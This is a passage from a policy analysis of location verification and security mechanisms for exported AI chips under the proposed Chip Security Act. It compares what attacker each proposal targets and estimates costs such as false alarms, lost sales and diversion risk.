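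Higher costs would matter more if they made smugglers give up or delayed deliveries by a year. Losing a supplier hurts a smuggling network more than an 11% price increase does. The IAPS argument is therefore a good reason to pay for a check, but it doesn't show whether the check would limit the largest training runs.

### What happened to CNAS's plan to harden chips in stages?

CNAS proposed a more ambitious plan in its 2024 report. Chip makers would start with firmware, which they can update on chips already sold, then make chips tamper-evident and finally tamper-resistant. These stages roughly match the three CNAS settings described earlier, from minimally to openly adversarial.

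CNAS published the report in January 2024 and expected the work to take 18 months to four years, so work begun immediately would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. By December 2026, the first stage was partly in place, and no chip maker seemed to have announced the last stage for AI chips.

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips. It confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A year later it made the tool mandatory for foreign neoclouds, and Martin quotes the company describing it as a way to fight "possible smuggling and diversion". The tool estimates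 a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Nvidia's target attacker also has to be inferred. Its requirement works on companies that want to stay in good standing with Nvidia, which puts it near the bottom of the CNAS scale. Martin reports that Nvidia is also setting up a national security and global intelligence team, which might help it recognize front companies before they get chips. Neither measure protects a key from someone who takes the chip apart.

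CNAS was probably right to put the stages in this order, since the software was ready first and can be improved while the hardware is being developed. The risk is that companies and regulators stop after the first stage. Under the deadlines in the June version of the Act, Commerce could decide on stronger mechanisms as late as 2030, and it could decide against them.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, wants stricter rules sooner. He told MIT Technology Review of plans for a 2027 bill under which an advanced chip would need a license to operate, and someone would have to verify that license before the chip could connect. The bill would target anyone holding a diverted chip, including a buyer willing to let it stop reporting its location. But a state could probably defeat a license enforced only by firmware, so the bill would depend on the hardware stages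 that CNAS proposed and nobody has completed.

### Why do treaty designers start with states?

Baker and colleagues, Ansari, and the studies of treaty verification discussed earlier all explicitly design for states. They have to, because the party that might cheat on an agreement between governments is a government. A check that catches every private smuggler would not reassure the United States or China that the other was keeping its promises.

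But the state in a treaty has agreed to let others verify its behavior. Inspectors can count its chips, look for signs of tampering and interview its staff, none of which they could do with chips smuggled into Shanghai. Baker and colleagues take advantage of this by combining six partly independent kinds of evidence, including monitoring devices attached outside the chips and reports from whistleblowers. A state would have to defeat several of these at once. Treaty designers face the most capable attacker, but they can therefore require less of the chip than someone who relies on a single mechanism.

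But they need much more complete coverage. Suppose a register lists 20 million chips, roughly the number in the world, and accounts for 99% of them. That would more than satisfy an export agency. But the missing 1% is 200,000 chips, and if they are as fast as H100s, a single government that held them all could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about 73 days.

A treaty check also has to let each side verify the other's compliance. Under the Chip Security Act, American companies and officials would run the system, and the June version exempts chips inside the United States. China could not use it to confirm that American developers were respecting a limit. China would also have to trust that Nvidia hadn't issued false identities for chips, since Nvidia makes the keys.

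The Act would let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which could still be useful for a treaty. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory because governments could later use it to verify an agreement. This seems right, and the record would be easy to start now but very hard to reconstruct in ten years. It would only be a starting point, because another government would want to check the entries for itself.

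### Why does the industry oppose a mandate?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that mandatory chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also opposes a mandate. The main objections are that the technology isn't ready, that foreign buyers would stop trusting American chips, and that a new security feature can introduce weaknesses.

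Foster disputes the claim that location verification isn't feasible. When Nvidia's representatives discussed the technical questions with Foster, they said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Foster. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. This is one politician's memory of private conversations, but Nvidia's later behavior supports it. Nvidia announced its requirement for foreign neoclouds 18 days after the interview, which took place on 12 November 2026.

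Foster's account doesn't show that companies can build a check that resists a skilled attacker. The Act accepts audits and written statements as well as pings, so a company that doesn't know how to build such a check can still truthfully say it could comply. "Potentially infeasible" now looks wrong for software pings on new Nvidia chips. "Untested" is still fair, since nobody has published a test in which well-funded people tried to defeat the system on thousands of chips. Both descriptions are accurate for hardware meant to withstand states.

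The objection about trust has some precedent. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20. The Chinese embassy, quoted by Chow, responded to the three chip bills by saying that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains serves nobody. China's opposition is a weak argument against a check meant to keep chips out of China. The opinion of buyers in Malaysia, Brazil or the Gulf matters more, because they have done nothing wrong and could buy other chips.

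Stronger mechanisms also make new security weaknesses a bigger problem. A flaw in a location tool could let an intruder see where a customer's chips are or get into its servers, but a flaw in a licensing system could let the intruder turn the chips off. To address this, Huizenga's text directs Commerce to prioritize privacy and cybersecurity and to examine whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. So supporters mostly defend a simple check, while the industry's best arguments are about the more powerful systems that might follow it.

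### How much of the dispute is about aims?

| Proposal | Whom it has to defeat | Is the target stated? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's neocloud requirement | Customers who want to keep buying | Inferred | Missing chips come to light |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling networks and front companies | Inferred from its methods and its sponsor's announcement | Someone finds the diversion |
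| Avellar and Grunewald | Smugglers in general | Inferred, though they state their measure of success | Smuggling costs more |
| CNAS's 2024 plan | Cautious companies at first, adversaries with nothing to hide at the end | Stated | Each stage withstands its own setting |
| Foster's planned bill | Anyone holding a diverted chip | Inferred | The chip doesn't run |
| Petrie's off-switches | A private project with about $1 billion, and ideally a state | Stated | The chips don't run in large numbers |
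| Treaty verification | States | Stated | Each government can tell whether the other is complying |

Much of the apparent disagreement between proposals comes from their different aims. Avellar and Grunewald assess what works against smugglers now, while Baker and colleagues assess whether a rival government could trust a chip to report on itself. Avellar and Grunewald can be right that pings are worth deploying even if Baker and colleagues are right that chip security has severe unsolved problems. Citing those problems as a reason not to deploy pings against smugglers confuses the two aims.

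Supporters can make the same mistake if they promise that the Act will keep frontier computing power out of China. That would require preventing the use of diverted chips, and the Act contains no mechanism for doing so. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom Faisal quotes, supports the three bills for a more limited purpose, so that "we can tell what country" each exported chip goes to, which is a reasonable aim for export enforcement.

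Even people who share the aim of stopping the use of diverted chips disagree about whether hardware can resist a state at an acceptable price, and only attempts to break real chips will show who is right. They also disagree about whether Washington should have the power to turn off computers in other countries, which is a political question that no experiment can settle.

### What would the wrong target cost?

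Designing for a low target costs little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten additional BIS employees. Adding the upper estimate for landmark servers brings the total to less than $15 million a year, or the price of about 480 chips.

The Congressional Budget Office found that the Act's mandates on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, but this estimate leaves out the cost of building the security mechanisms. It covers only requests for information from companies that don't need an export license. Companies already need permission to export these chips, so budget rules don't count new conditions on that permission, including the requirement to build the mechanisms, as mandates.

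Protecting chips against stronger attackers could cost much more, though nobody has a good figure. If the protection made each chip 2% slower, a million chips would do the work of 980,000, a loss equivalent to 20,000 chips worth about $620 million. If the goal is only to catch front companies, most of that money would be wasted.

Aiming too high causes delay if regulators wait for perfect hardware. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, smugglers would move about 960,000 H100e in two years. A simple software check that stopped a quarter of them would keep out 240,000, more than enough for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations. Aiming too low can also cause delay, if companies treat the software check as sufficient and start on hardware years later than they could have. Deploying the software while developing the hardware would avoid both delays.

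A false alarm from a location check mainly wastes an investigator's time. At the 40 false alarms a month assumed earlier, each of the ten new BIS employees would have four to investigate, in addition to writing regulations and processing licenses. With an operating license, however, a false alarm can stop an honest customer's work. A $31,000 chip that lasts four years costs about $21 a day, so a 10,000-chip data center that loses its license for a day wastes over $210,000 in hardware alone, and its customers may leave.

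Lost sales could exceed all of these costs. If a license requirement made one foreign company cancel an order for 10,000 B200s, the suppliers would lose about $310 million in revenue, as much as the landmark servers would cost over 25 years at the upper estimate. Huizenga's text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and certain other conditions are met, but only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

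A target that is too low can also reduce sales, because governments that can't find smuggled chips tend to restrict whole countries. The November 2026 license requirements for Malaysia and its neighbors are an example. Supporters of the Act hope a working check would let governments loosen restrictions. According to the findings in the original bill, *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Rep. Huizenga's office, security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partners.

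This is attractive for chip makers, but it makes a weak check more dangerous. Suppose BIS would normally license 50,000 B200s for a risky market, and smugglers would divert 10% of them, or 5,000, to China. If a location check cuts the diversion rate to 5%, and BIS licenses 200,000 chips as a result, smugglers would divert 10,000, twice as many as without the check.

BIS could avoid this by finding out how hard the check is to defeat before relaxing any rules. The June version of the Act reverses that order. Within 210 days, Commerce would recommend changes that allow more flexible exports, but its first estimate of what attackers would have to spend to defeat stronger protections at scale would not be due for two years.
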